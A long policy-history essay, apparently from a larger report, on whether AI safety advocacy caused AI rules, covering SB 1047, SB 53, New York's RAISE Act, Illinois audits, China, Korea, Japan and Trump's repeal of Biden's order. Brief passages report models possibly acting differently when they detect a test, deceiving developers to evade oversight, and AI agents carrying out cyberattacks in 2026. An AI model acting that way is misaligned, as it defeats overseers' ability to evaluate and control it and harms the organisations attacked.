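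Other critics thought Barnett was extrapolating from a few good months. One warned that the trend might stall or reverse without continued work by advocates. Another imagined a world in which ChatGPT made AI seem helpful and easy to control, business leaders and academics kept quiet about extinction, and Britain held a summit on innovation instead of safety. Durland feared that governments would delay or weaken their plans and then turn to the next crisis.

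The two sides also disagreed about how much regulation would be enough. One commenter found the new policies only slightly encouraging and said that little short of a halt to AI development would greatly reduce their alarm. Barnett accepted that this dispute came down mainly to how hard it is to align AI with human intentions. Barnett later argued in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that alignment is probably fairly easy because judging an action is usually easier than producing it. On this view, people could train a model slightly more capable than themselves and use it to help align the next one. If that is correct, ordinary regulation may be enough, but if alignment is very hard, campaigning for stricter rules could be worthwhile even though milder ones were coming anyway.

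### Why the forecast can't settle the argument

A critic of the essay bet that Barnett's forecast would come true. The critic explained that the bet was about the actual world, where advocates would keep working, but that the disagreement was about a world without them. Barnett replied that forecasts about a world without advocates had relatively little value, since advocates would almost certainly intervene. That is a sensible reason not to bet on such a world, but it leaves the claim that regulation comes "by default" without a direct test.

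Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of strict US rules by 2035 is 75% under Barnett's theory. It might also be 75% under the rival theory, that such rules depend on advocates, because the US has advocates. Seeing the rules pass would then not favor either theory. In a country with no advocates, the chance might still be 75% under Barnett's theory but only 20% under the rival. Someone who began equally confident in the two theories would become 79% confident in Barnett's if that country passed strict rules by 2035, and 24% confident in it if the country did not.

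Secrecy makes the American evidence harder to judge. A commenter who worked at OpenAI observed that people in Washington often cannot discuss their part in policies such as the executive order, so outsiders tend to undervalue their contributions. Secrecy would also make exaggerated claims of influence harder to detect. The commenter gave ChatGPT a large role too. They argued that people worry about AI risk roughly in proportion to how seriously they take the prospect of human-level AI, and that the wave of regulation was probably not feasible before ChatGPT's release.

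### The forecasts three years later

| Forecast from November 2023 | What had happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US rules on uncovering AI deception before 2035 (Barnett) | The deadline is more than eight years away | Open |
| Rules become stricter as AI improves (Barnett) | Stricter in the EU and some US states; looser in Washington in 2025 | Mixed |
| Governments take AI deception seriously (Barnett) | Britain's institute studies whether models behave differently when they detect a test | Right, at least in Britain |
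| The trend could reverse (a critic) | Trump revoked Biden's order, and Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name | Right for 2025 |
| Governments delay or weaken their plans (Durland) | The Commerce Department never completed its reporting rule; EU negotiators dropped outside audits | Largely right |

One commenter also gave a 40% chance that by late 2025 respected safety researchers from different camps would clearly call the executive order largely unhelpful or disappointing. Some people in the movement came to regret the order, but the forecast cannot be scored fairly because the commenter did not specify who had to say so.

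Events in 2025 fit Barnett's theory poorly. Models became more capable, but the US government removed its only reporting rules for them. Barnett had expected rules to become stricter as the public grew more afraid of losing control of AI. Concern in Pew's surveys has barely changed since August 2023, although Pew asked about AI in daily life rather than loss of control. Events fitted the theory better in 2026, when models were more capable and the government returned to AI safety. The removal of the rules also suggests that advocacy is not enough, because advocates were still active in 2025 and failed to prevent it.

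In November 2023, Martin cited the British institute's plans to test for deception as proof that at least one government would study the problem before any serious case had occurred. This seems at first to favour Barnett, but people who already shared the movement's concerns ran the institute, so this was not a government acting by default. The Bletchley summit may better show what officials notice without prompting. An account from the summit, quoted in another reply, reported almost no discussion of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, perhaps because the agents of the time were mediocre. Three years later, the first incidents that the EU's AI Office investigated involved agents.

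### China's rules on AI

The commenter who expected an order like the Blueprint also suggested looking at China, where fear of extinction from AI was less common and had less influence. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024), China's government was among the first to regulate AI nationally, and it did so one use at a time. China had three main sets of rules by August 2023.

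| Subject | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Let users turn off personal recommendations; protect delivery workers from unreasonable schedules; register algorithms that can influence public opinion |
| Deepfakes and other synthetic media | January 2023 | Label artificial content; check users' identities; tell users to get consent before editing a person's face or voice |
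| Generative AI offered to the public | August 2023 | Use lawfully obtained training data; respect "core socialist values"; pass a security assessment if the service can influence public opinion |

The ministries issued the deepfake rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. China therefore adopted two of the three sets of rules before ChatGPT's release and without a strong safety movement, and all three were in force before Biden signed his order. This supports Barnett on the amount of regulation, because it shows that a government can have its own reasons to regulate AI early and extensively.

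Those reasons do not apply easily to the United States. The Chinese Communist Party wants to control what the public reads, and an algorithm that selects news or writes answers threatens that control. China's government can also issue binding rules without winning a vote in a divided legislature, although Chun and colleagues stress that the process is less centralised than it looks, because mid-level officials, academics, companies and think tanks help shape the rules. An American president who wanted to regulate chatbots' political content would face the First Amendment, and any statute would have to pass Congress.

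The content of China's rules supports the critics. None of the three sets of rules has a compute threshold, makes developers report large training runs, or requires tests for help with biological weapons or for escape from human control. A draft Chinese standard from October 2023 called for checks on training data and for red-teaming, but it dealt mainly with matters such as forbidden political content and discrimination. The commenter who raised the comparison with China thought that safety researchers might have inspired the testing, but that it was more likely a common-sense response to a system that might misbehave. Officials who have never heard of the safety movement will therefore probably test AI systems, but for the failures they already fear.

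China is still not a pure case of regulation without safety ideas. Another commenter cited a 2018 Chinese white paper that called for regulating and assessing AI systems that might threaten humans, and a 2019 one that described concerns about self-improving algorithms. Chinese companies were also behind American ones in 2023, so Beijing had less reason to write rules for frontier AI. That gap, rather than weak advocacy in China, may explain some of the difference in content.

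### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan are democracies with no safety movement comparable to those in America and Britain, and they adopted very different policies. Korean legislators had introduced general AI bills before ChatGPT. The National Assembly passed a combined law in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies must label generated content and manage risks in "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations have additional safety duties. The maximum fine, however, is only 30 million won, or about $20,000.

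Japan's parliament passed a law in May 2025 that mainly promotes AI research and use. The government can investigate harmful cases and advise companies, but the law contains no fines. The default could be a law like Japan's, which imposes almost nothing on developers, or one like South Korea's, which includes binding duties and a category for frontier AI.

The Korean threshold makes that second reading doubtful, because Biden's 2023 order used the same number. Korean officials could have taken it from the order, from California or from international discussions, and RAND's staff had helped put the idea of a threshold into American policy. Advocacy in one country can shape law in another that has few advocates of its own. Foreign comparisons therefore tend to overstate how much frontier regulation would come by default, especially after 2023.

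### Did advocates move too early?

By December 2024 some people in AI policy thought that the campaigns had done more harm than good. Anton Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that safety organisations had tried to achieve too much in the policy window that opened after ChatGPT. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. Biden's order was in danger, and the EU's AI Act was unpopular in the member states that mattered most for AI. Leicht doubted that these efforts had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely.

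Leicht accepted that the campaigns had drawn attention to AI risk, but argued that AI would probably cause medium-sized harms before it became extremely dangerous, and that those harms would have drawn attention anyway. Leicht also thought the early campaigns had created lasting problems. Warnings about AI-designed pathogens had made the danger seem too urgent to some officials, so advocates lost credibility when early evidence showed limited risk. Rules against future dangers created paperwork immediately but no benefits that voters could notice. In California, technology companies and academics who favoured openly available models had joined together to oppose the proposed law, and Leicht expected them to be more effective next time because they now knew one another.

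The best reply to the claim about later harms is that laws take a long time to write and, in Kingdon's account, a policy window is useful mainly to people who already have a proposal. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the rules on general-purpose AI became enforceable in August 2026. When AI agents broke into companies' systems in 2026, the AI Office could investigate because legislators had settled its powers years earlier. If advocates and MEPs had waited for such an incident, the EU would probably have started legislating only then, and the process would have run into the 2030s.

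Leicht's argument about the opposition is stronger, although industry would have organised without provocation from safety advocates. The number of federal AI lobbyists in the United States rose sharply in 2023, before SB 1047 was introduced, and many of them worked for businesses that only used AI. The bill gave industry and its academic allies a common target. Early campaigns therefore probably brought organised opposition forward by a year or so rather than creating it.

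Leicht considered the AI safety institutes the great success of the period because they built expertise, met little resistance and could later recommend rules with a credibility that campaigners lack. This part of the assessment has held up well, since both the British and the American institutes survived the political change of 2025. But they survived partly because they had no power over companies, and much of the American institute's early work came from the order that Leicht considered too contentious. Building only institutes would have given governments good information about dangerous models but little power to act on it.

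The rest of the forecast has been partly right so far. As Leicht expected, Trump revoked the order, seven weeks after the article appeared, and the incidents of 2026 renewed attention to AI risk. The stronger opposition has had less success than Leicht predicted. California enacted a frontier-model law in 2025, and Congress twice failed to pass a ban on state AI laws. Leicht also doubted that the EU's rules would reach the leading developers, but the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic by October 2026. The forecast about comprehensive legislation remains open until 2028.

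The pace of progress complicates the advice to wait. Leicht cited models that could assist large cyberattacks as an example of something that did not yet exist. Sixteen months later, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. By waiting for concrete dangers, advocates could have kept more goodwill with only a short delay, but governments would have had very little time to write rules once the dangers were visible. Leicht accepted that the argument is weaker if AI can jump to serious danger without a smaller disaster first.

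### Did behind-the-scenes work do more harm than good?

A harsher criticism followed Trump's election. In *All of lukeprog's Comments + Replies*, an Open Philanthropy official who posts as lukeprog had listed examples of concrete progress on the worst risks from AI: the network of safety institutes, the draft EU code of practice, companies' own safety policies and the export controls on chips. A commenter replied that these efforts had probably done more harm than good in total, but called this "very much not a confident guess".

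The commenter blamed the chip controls for feeding an arms race with China, and the company policies for delaying rules that did not depend on the companies' cooperation. The EU's AI Act seemed "very bad" overall to the commenter, who also thought Biden's order had made AI risk partisan by mixing extinction risk with disputes over present harms. The commenter believed many of these failures happened because advocates had worked in private, often without being able to state their real motives, and had attached their concerns to whatever politicians already cared about. When power changed hands, the advocates had little public support to fall back on.

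Any judgment that advocates did net harm, like any claim that they deserve credit, should count only what would have been different without them. Most of the AI Act would have existed anyway, so they are not to blame for its general faults, though they may be responsible for the extra duties it places on the most capable models. Rivalry over chips began under the first Trump administration, but former CSET staff probably brought the broad controls forward, and they share responsibility for any escalation that followed. Companies' voluntary promises may have delayed binding rules, but much of the list of tests in Biden's order came from the promises of July 2023.

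The charge is strongest when applied to the order, because without section 4.2 there would have been no tests for dangerous models for Republicans to attack. Either way, Congress was not close to requiring such tests by law.

Private work can also be honest. In a discussion of *The invisible side of AI governance*, a post on insider policy work, one participant accepted that trusted advisers are tempted to avoid unwelcome subjects. The participant proposed that they state openly what they believe and why, so that officials can trust their reasoning rather than rely on them for political cover. Public and private work may also help each other. One commenter thought that the Future of Life Institute's pause letter had started a public conversation in Europe that made The Future Society's quieter meetings with policymakers more productive.

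The alternative is a movement with many more members. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, AI safety work traditionally excluded the public by design, and current worries about jobs and fairness could lead voters to care about the larger risks. Leicht would see a danger in this, because alliances with unions and civil-rights groups had already made safety laws easier to dismiss as attempts to slow AI down. Yet the quiet approach also had a weakness. A few specialists had been enough to get reporting rules into Biden's order, but when Trump revoked it in January 2025, few voters knew the rules had existed.

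## State laws on frontier models, 2024 to 2026

California enacted the first American law on frontier model safety eight months after Trump revoked Biden's order. New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Events alone don't explain these laws well. The first full bill reached the California legislature in February 2024, nearly a year after GPT-4 and the pause letter, with no comparable event in between.

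California also keeps good records of who is behind a bill. Committee reports name both its "author", who is a legislator, and its "sponsors", the outside groups that propose the bill or help write it and then lobby for it.

### Scott Wiener's outline of September 2023

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's main frontier bills. In September 2023 he published SB 294, an outline that could not become law that year but let him collect comments. His office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, describes its main parts. Developers that used more than a certain amount of computing power would have to disclose how they tested their models and how they would respond to signs of danger. They would also be liable for foreseeable harm. Large cloud companies would have to check who their customers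 were, and the state would build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small firms.

Wiener published the outline several weeks before Biden signed his order, so the order cannot have given Wiener the idea of a compute threshold. It may have supplied the number, since the outline had none and the bill of February 2024 used the order's figure of 10^26 operations.

Both ChatGPT and safety researchers influenced the outline. Wiener's office cited the chatbot as evidence of how quickly AI was improving and consulted the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that had tested GPT-4. Its founder, Paul Christiano, wanted AI labs to have clear policies for detecting dangerous capabilities early and responding to them. That year Wiener had also attended "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology, according to a *New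 York Times* article quoted by Astral Codex Ten, a blog widely read in the safety movement. The blog's author adds that a former girlfriend had explained AI risk to Wiener at somebody's request. Legislators in all 50 states had heard of ChatGPT, but few of them, unlike Wiener, represented a city where many people worked on AI safety.

### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), developers would have had to protect a model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol before training it. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and they could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required them to hire outside auditors.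 Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for a repeat offence.

Three groups sponsored the bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the nonprofit that had organised the extinction statement. Encode Justice, later called Encode, began as a youth organisation. Economic Security California Action is a progressive group whose main concern was not catastrophe. It wants the public to share AI's benefits, and Astral Codex Ten credits it with the CalCompute proposal.

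Opponents appeared within weeks. ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) argued that the bill would needlessly hold back American innovation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress among the opponents. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. Wiener complained to Axios, in *California's AI safety squeeze* (2024), that the technology sector included "people who just don't want any regulation".

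Academics were divided over the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had founded an AI company backed by Andreessen Horowitz, warned that the shutdown requirement would destroy open-source AI. The AI researcher Andrew Ng told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that start-ups would have to hire lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". But Hinton, Bengio and two other scholars called the bill "remarkably light-touch" for the scale of the danger.

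The companies' behaviour suggests that their public warnings did not produce this legislation. Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency in May 2023, but fifteen months later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a state bill that required no licence. Elon Musk and his company xAI supported the bill, and Anthropic came to favour it after Wiener accepted some of the company's proposed changes.

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, and the Senate passed it by 30 to 9 the next day. In a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, Californians favoured it by 62% to 25%. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it regulated models by size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. Anonymous supporters of the bill told Astral Codex Ten that wealthy technology investors with long-standing ties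 to Newsom had persuaded him. These supporters had lost a bitter fight, and their evidence consists mostly of personal connections. Lobbying did take place, but nobody has shown that it caused the veto.

In the Washington lobbying data that Baumgartner and colleagues collected, the president's position mattered more than anything else. The executive was also decisive in California in 2024, when advocates got a bill through both chambers and the governor vetoed it. The bill probably would not have existed without its sponsors, but no event had made a veto politically dangerous.

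### The governor's expert group

Newsom also wrote that California could not afford to wait for a catastrophe, and appointed a group to recommend something better. Li co-led it with Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge. Li was one of the bill's best-known critics, so advocates had good reason to expect little from the group.

Wiener tied his next bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), to the panel. The text of 7 January 2025 was a single statement of intent that mentioned the panel's findings. Wiener soon added whistleblower protections and the CalCompute plan, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May, before it contained safety rules. He added those in July, after the panel's final report had recommended disclosure of safety practices, incident reporting and independent evaluation.

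Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. The Secure AI Project, an AI safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor this time. On 5 September 2025 the legislature narrowed the bill again. The Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 7 a week later, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

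### The two texts compared

The main evidence on who changed what is *SB 53* (2025), an 11 September report by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It lists the late cuts and describes them as a response to opposition.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Those above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for firms with over $500 million in revenue | Opponents got the revenue limit raised from $100 million |
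| Safety plan | Detailed measures before training | Publish a plan of the developer's own design and follow it | Expert group; companies' existing practice |
| Full shutdown | Required | Not required | Veto |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a summary of the risk assessment | Veto |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required | Opponents removed audits planned from 2030 |
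| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Expert group wanted reporting; the slower deadline suits companies |
| Risks from a company's internal use of its models | No separate report | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months | Expert group; opponents kept them secret |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, except contractors | Opponents removed contractors |
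| Large cloud customers | Providers must check them | No duty | Wiener did not revive it |
| Highest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Opponents got it cut from $10 million |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes | Economic Security California Action |

Wiener gave up the strongest parts of SB 1047 before negotiations on the new text began. The veto had made the shutdown duty, the ban on releasing dangerous models and a proposed regulatory board look hopeless. Industry then secured most of the cuts made in September. The companies prevailed on audits over both the sponsors and the governor's panel. The panel had also warned that revenue thresholds would miss small firms with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek, but legislators kept such a threshold and raised it.

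The expert panel still gave SB 53 much of what SB 1047 had lacked. It wrote that advanced systems might deceive people to get around oversight, so governments needed to know about models that companies used internally. SB 53 requires reports on such use and counts some cases of a model deceiving its developer as serious incidents, even if nobody has been hurt. Because a panel led partly by Li had endorsed a central worry of safety researchers, Wiener could justify these duties more persuasively than the sponsors could have. But Newsom had created the panel because he vetoed the sponsors' bill, so its report was also an indirect result of their campaign.

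Credit for the published safety plans is harder to assign. Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as putting companies' voluntary commitments into law, which suggests that companies had written the policy first. But Wiener's September 2023 outline already required such plans and used the phrase "responsible scaling". Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for tightening safeguards as its models improve, later that month. Christiano was promoting the idea to both legislators and laboratories. Companies later told legislators that they already did most of what SB 53 required, but advocates had helped to create some of that practice.

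### Anthropic's endorsement and a critic's change of mind

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, days before the final votes. It told the committee that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It contrasted them with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and argued that, without SB 53, competition might tempt companies to weaken their safety work.

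By the time Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the Senate had voted on the bill once, two Assembly committees had approved it with no votes against, and the September cuts to it had been published. The endorsement probably mattered more to Newsom than to legislators, because it made the bill difficult to present as an attack on California's AI industry. Since the bill mostly matched Anthropic's existing practice, it placed little burden on the company while also binding its rivals.

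New capabilities also changed some minds. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, had opposed SB 1047. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Ball supported SB 53 after reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, impressed him. But right after the 2024 veto, Ball had suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces, such as transparency and whistleblower protection. SB 53 did roughly that, so better models and a milder text both help explain his support.

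Without the sponsors, California would probably not have enacted a frontier law in 2025. Other factors could also explain the law: the models had improved, the federal government had dropped its reporting rules, and Anthropic wanted some regulation. But only Wiener got a comparable bill through either chamber, and he relied on the same small group of organisations from 2023 onwards.

### New York's RAISE Act

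Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 5 March 2025, five months after the veto of California's SB 1047. New York's records do not list outside sponsors as California's do, so the best evidence of the bill's origin is its text. The version passed in June 2025 shared SB 1047's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million, its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Four matches in a bill introduced so soon after the veto make SB 1047 the likely main source.

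Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law.

| | RAISE, passed June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main size limit for a developer | $100 million spent on training compute | $500 million revenue | $500 million revenue |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for most serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
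| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Special state office | No | No | Yes, in the financial regulator |

New York started from California's failed bill, but its final law is close to the one California enacted, except that it requires faster reporting, sets higher fines for repeat offences and creates a dedicated office. The text depended heavily on the California negotiations. Hochul could have cited SB 1047 as the model for a strict New York law if Newsom had signed it, but after he signed a milder bill, companies could ask her to match that one.

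Illinois then enacted a third law, which "closely tracks" the definitions, thresholds and structure of the first two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The three laws are therefore not independent successes for advocates. If SB 53 had failed, the other two would probably have looked very different or not existed.

### How audits came back in 2026

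Illinois added the audits that California had removed. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and large developers must now hire an independent auditor every year. The auditors check whether a company has followed its own safety plan (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), but not whether the plan is good enough.

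OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, ten months after California had dropped audits to satisfy industry. The main change in those ten months was that models had become more capable. Anthropic withheld Mythos in April 2026, and in June Amodei wrote that the risks were now "clearly here" and called for compulsory outside testing. Advocates had continued to propose audits since SB 1047, but audits became law only after the models' capabilities had alarmed the companies that would have to pay for them.

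On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two more California AI bills. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, requires the state to designate "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI systems. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a register of AI auditors. Newsom mentioned "recent incidents" when he signed them, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. That July, an OpenAI test had led to a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face.

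| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | McNerney introduces SB 813 |
| June 2025 | The governor's expert group publishes its final report |
| 27 January 2026 | The Senate passes SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 |
| 1 July 2026 | An Assembly committee considers SB 813, while AB 1405 waits in the Senate's appropriations committee |
| July 2026 | The Hugging Face attack |
| 9 September 2026 | Newsom signs both bills |

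The dates of introduction and Senate passage in FastDemocracy's *SB 813*, a legislative tracking page, show that the incidents did not prompt the bill. The expert group did not prompt it either, since Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it four months before the group's final report. The group's work may still have won the bill votes, and a press release from McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, presents the law as carrying out one of the group's main recommendations.

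Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored SB 813. The bill's early version would have let private bodies certify AI systems and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection was gone by 1 July 2026, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) described a seven-member state commission that would instead set standards for auditors. To explain why the commission was needed, the committee listed many earlier failures to pass audit requirements. Legislators had removed audit clauses from SB 53 and from bills on health care and companion chatbots, and business groups had objected that AI auditing had no professional standards. The two bills addressed that objection by creating a system for choosing and checking auditors, which Fathom and the legislators had worked out before the summer's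 incidents.

The incidents did not make the final text much stronger either. It assigns the task to the Government Operations Agency instead of a new commission. The agency has until January 2028 to designate the verification organisations and until January 2029 to set up the register, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Neither law requires developers to be audited or includes SB 1047's shutdown duty.

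The incidents could have helped the bills in the last two months. On 1 July AB 1405 was in the "suspense file", where the appropriations committee holds costly bills before approving or quietly killing them, and SB 813 could take effect only if AB 1405 became law. The attack on Hugging Face made both bills harder to kill. OpenAI announced its support for both on the day Newsom signed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while the Business Software Alliance still opposed them. Without the summer's incidents, the bills would have had perhaps a 65% chance of becoming law that year. The incidents raised that chance considerably, but Fathom and the two authors had supplied nearly all of the bills' content.

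### The attempts to override state laws

Congress could override all these laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. OpenAI had asked the White House for federal preemption that March. Amodei opposed the ten-year ban in *The New York Times*, so the companies were divided again.

Opposition to the ban was much broader than the safety movement. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors. Child safety groups feared that the ban would block rules on chatbots and social media, and musicians feared that it would block laws against AI copies of their voices. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, also lobbied against it.

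Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version of the ban on state AI laws, with exemptions for child safety and artists' rights, but then rejected it because she thought the exemptions were too weak. On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it because by then it had no chance. A few Republican senators had decided the outcome in the preceding days, citing concerns about children, artists and states' rights.

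Child safety groups and state officials could probably have defeated the ban without AI safety groups. The ban would have had perhaps an 85% chance of failing if no AI safety group had opposed it, and closer to 40% if child safety groups and state officials had not opposed it. Its defeat still mattered a great deal for frontier laws, because the version the House passed would have made SB 53 unenforceable.

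A second attempt at preemption, through the annual defence bill, failed in early December. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

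The order also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but exempt those on child safety. Child safety groups had helped protect frontier-model laws mainly because the 2025 proposals also threatened child safety laws. If Congress offered a reliable exemption for those laws, AI safety advocates and state officials would have fewer allies in defending SB 53.

### States with the same news and no sponsors

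Every state had the same national news about AI in 2023 and 2024, but none of the many AI laws that states enacted in those years set safety duties for developers of frontier models. Colorado's law of May 2024, the most ambitious, dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Utah required some businesses to disclose when customers were dealing with AI. Texas passed a broad AI law in June 2025, after two and a half years of AI progress since ChatGPT's release, and it too concentrated on harmful uses. Alarming news led states to legislate, but where no safety group supplied a bill on frontier models, they legislated on other AI issues.

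This comparison overstates the effect of advocacy because advocates choose where to work. California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and legislatures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a campaign a frontier law has a 30% chance of passing in a favorable state and a 5% chance in an unfavorable one, and that a sponsoring group adds 20 percentage points in either. If groups work only in favorable states, the law would pass in 50% of those states and 5% of the others. That 45-point gap would be more than twice the 20 points that advocacy added.

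Comparing bills within California is somewhat fairer, because the dozens of AI bills considered there in 2024 and 2025 faced the same legislators, newspapers and governor. The bills on companion chatbots, automated decisions and faked images had other supporters and addressed other harms, while the frontier bills that reached Newsom came from Wiener and the safety groups. Another legislator might have introduced them if Wiener had not, although the subject had few obvious political rewards. Only three frontier laws have been enacted, two of them copies, which is too few for a statistical test to settle the question.

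### What the states would have done without safety advocates

Without organised safety advocacy, there was perhaps a 10% chance that at least one state would have enacted a frontier safety law by the end of 2025. The chance would have risen to about 40% by December 2026, because Mythos, the Hugging Face attack and the companies' calls for regulation would have drawn state legislators' attention to the issue, and Congress had left it to the states. Advocates therefore probably brought the first law forward by at least a year.

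That year affected the content. A state that started in the summer of 2026 would probably have written rules about cyberattacks and incident reporting, with companies as its main advisers. It would have had less reason to require reports on models that companies use internally, or to treat a model's deception of its developer as an incident. Those requirements entered SB 53 through the expert group, which existed because of the fight over SB 1047. Published safety plans would probably have appeared either way, since the largest developers already had them by 2025.

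The groups that sponsored the laws have less influence over how long they last. A governor cannot revoke a statute, and the companies can accept duties that mostly match what they already do. The main threat is a federal law that overrides state laws, and in 2025 state officials and child safety groups did more than AI safety advocates to prevent one.

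## Washington drops AI safety and returns to it, January 2025 to June 2026

While states were writing laws on frontier AI, the federal government dropped its rules and, sixteen months later, adopted a weaker substitute. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and his officials spent the following year promoting AI and criticising people who feared it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Eight weeks later Trump signed an order on government access to such models before their release.

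This is the closest AI policy has come to a natural experiment, in which one possible cause changes while the others stay much the same. The same president and party held power before and after Mythos, and safety groups campaigned throughout. But the comparison is imperfect. David Sacks, an investor who opposed most regulation, left his post as Trump's AI adviser in late March, shortly before the Mythos announcement. Officials also had the midterm elections to consider.

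### One of 78 repeals

Trump ended Biden's order in a batch that the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) puts at 78 presidential orders and memoranda. Three days after ending the order, Trump used the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to tell officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

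The repeal changed little at first. Agencies had essentially finished the tasks Biden had given them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*. The table relies mainly on *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

| Work connected with Biden's order | Position after the repeal |
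|---|---|
| Regular reports on frontier models and computing clusters | Proposed in September 2024, never completed, now frozen |
| Reports by cloud companies on foreign customers' large training runs | Proposed in January 2024, never completed, now frozen |
| Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI | In force, but due for revision within 60 days |
| NIST's guidance on generative AI | Already published and likely to survive |
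| AI Safety Institute | Still open, because it rested on older Commerce Department powers |

The reporting rules that RAND had helped shape were still unfinished. According to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, the requirement to submit safety test results to the government ended on 20 January 2025.

The government lost less than this suggests, as long as developers cooperated. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and these outlasted the order. When Anthropic built Mythos, it briefed American officials even though no federal reporting rule remained. A legal duty to report would have mattered more if a developer had wanted to hide a dangerous capability.

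The repeal also shows that the order had little political protection. The Washington Times (2025) quoted a post by Bob Gourley, a former technology chief of the Defense Intelligence Agency, celebrating the end of an order that "AI doomers & decels worked so hard to put in place". "Decels" are people who want to slow AI down. The post shows that some of Trump's supporters saw the advocates' involvement as a reason to repeal the order, though a hostile post is poor evidence of who wrote it.

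### The testing programme that survived

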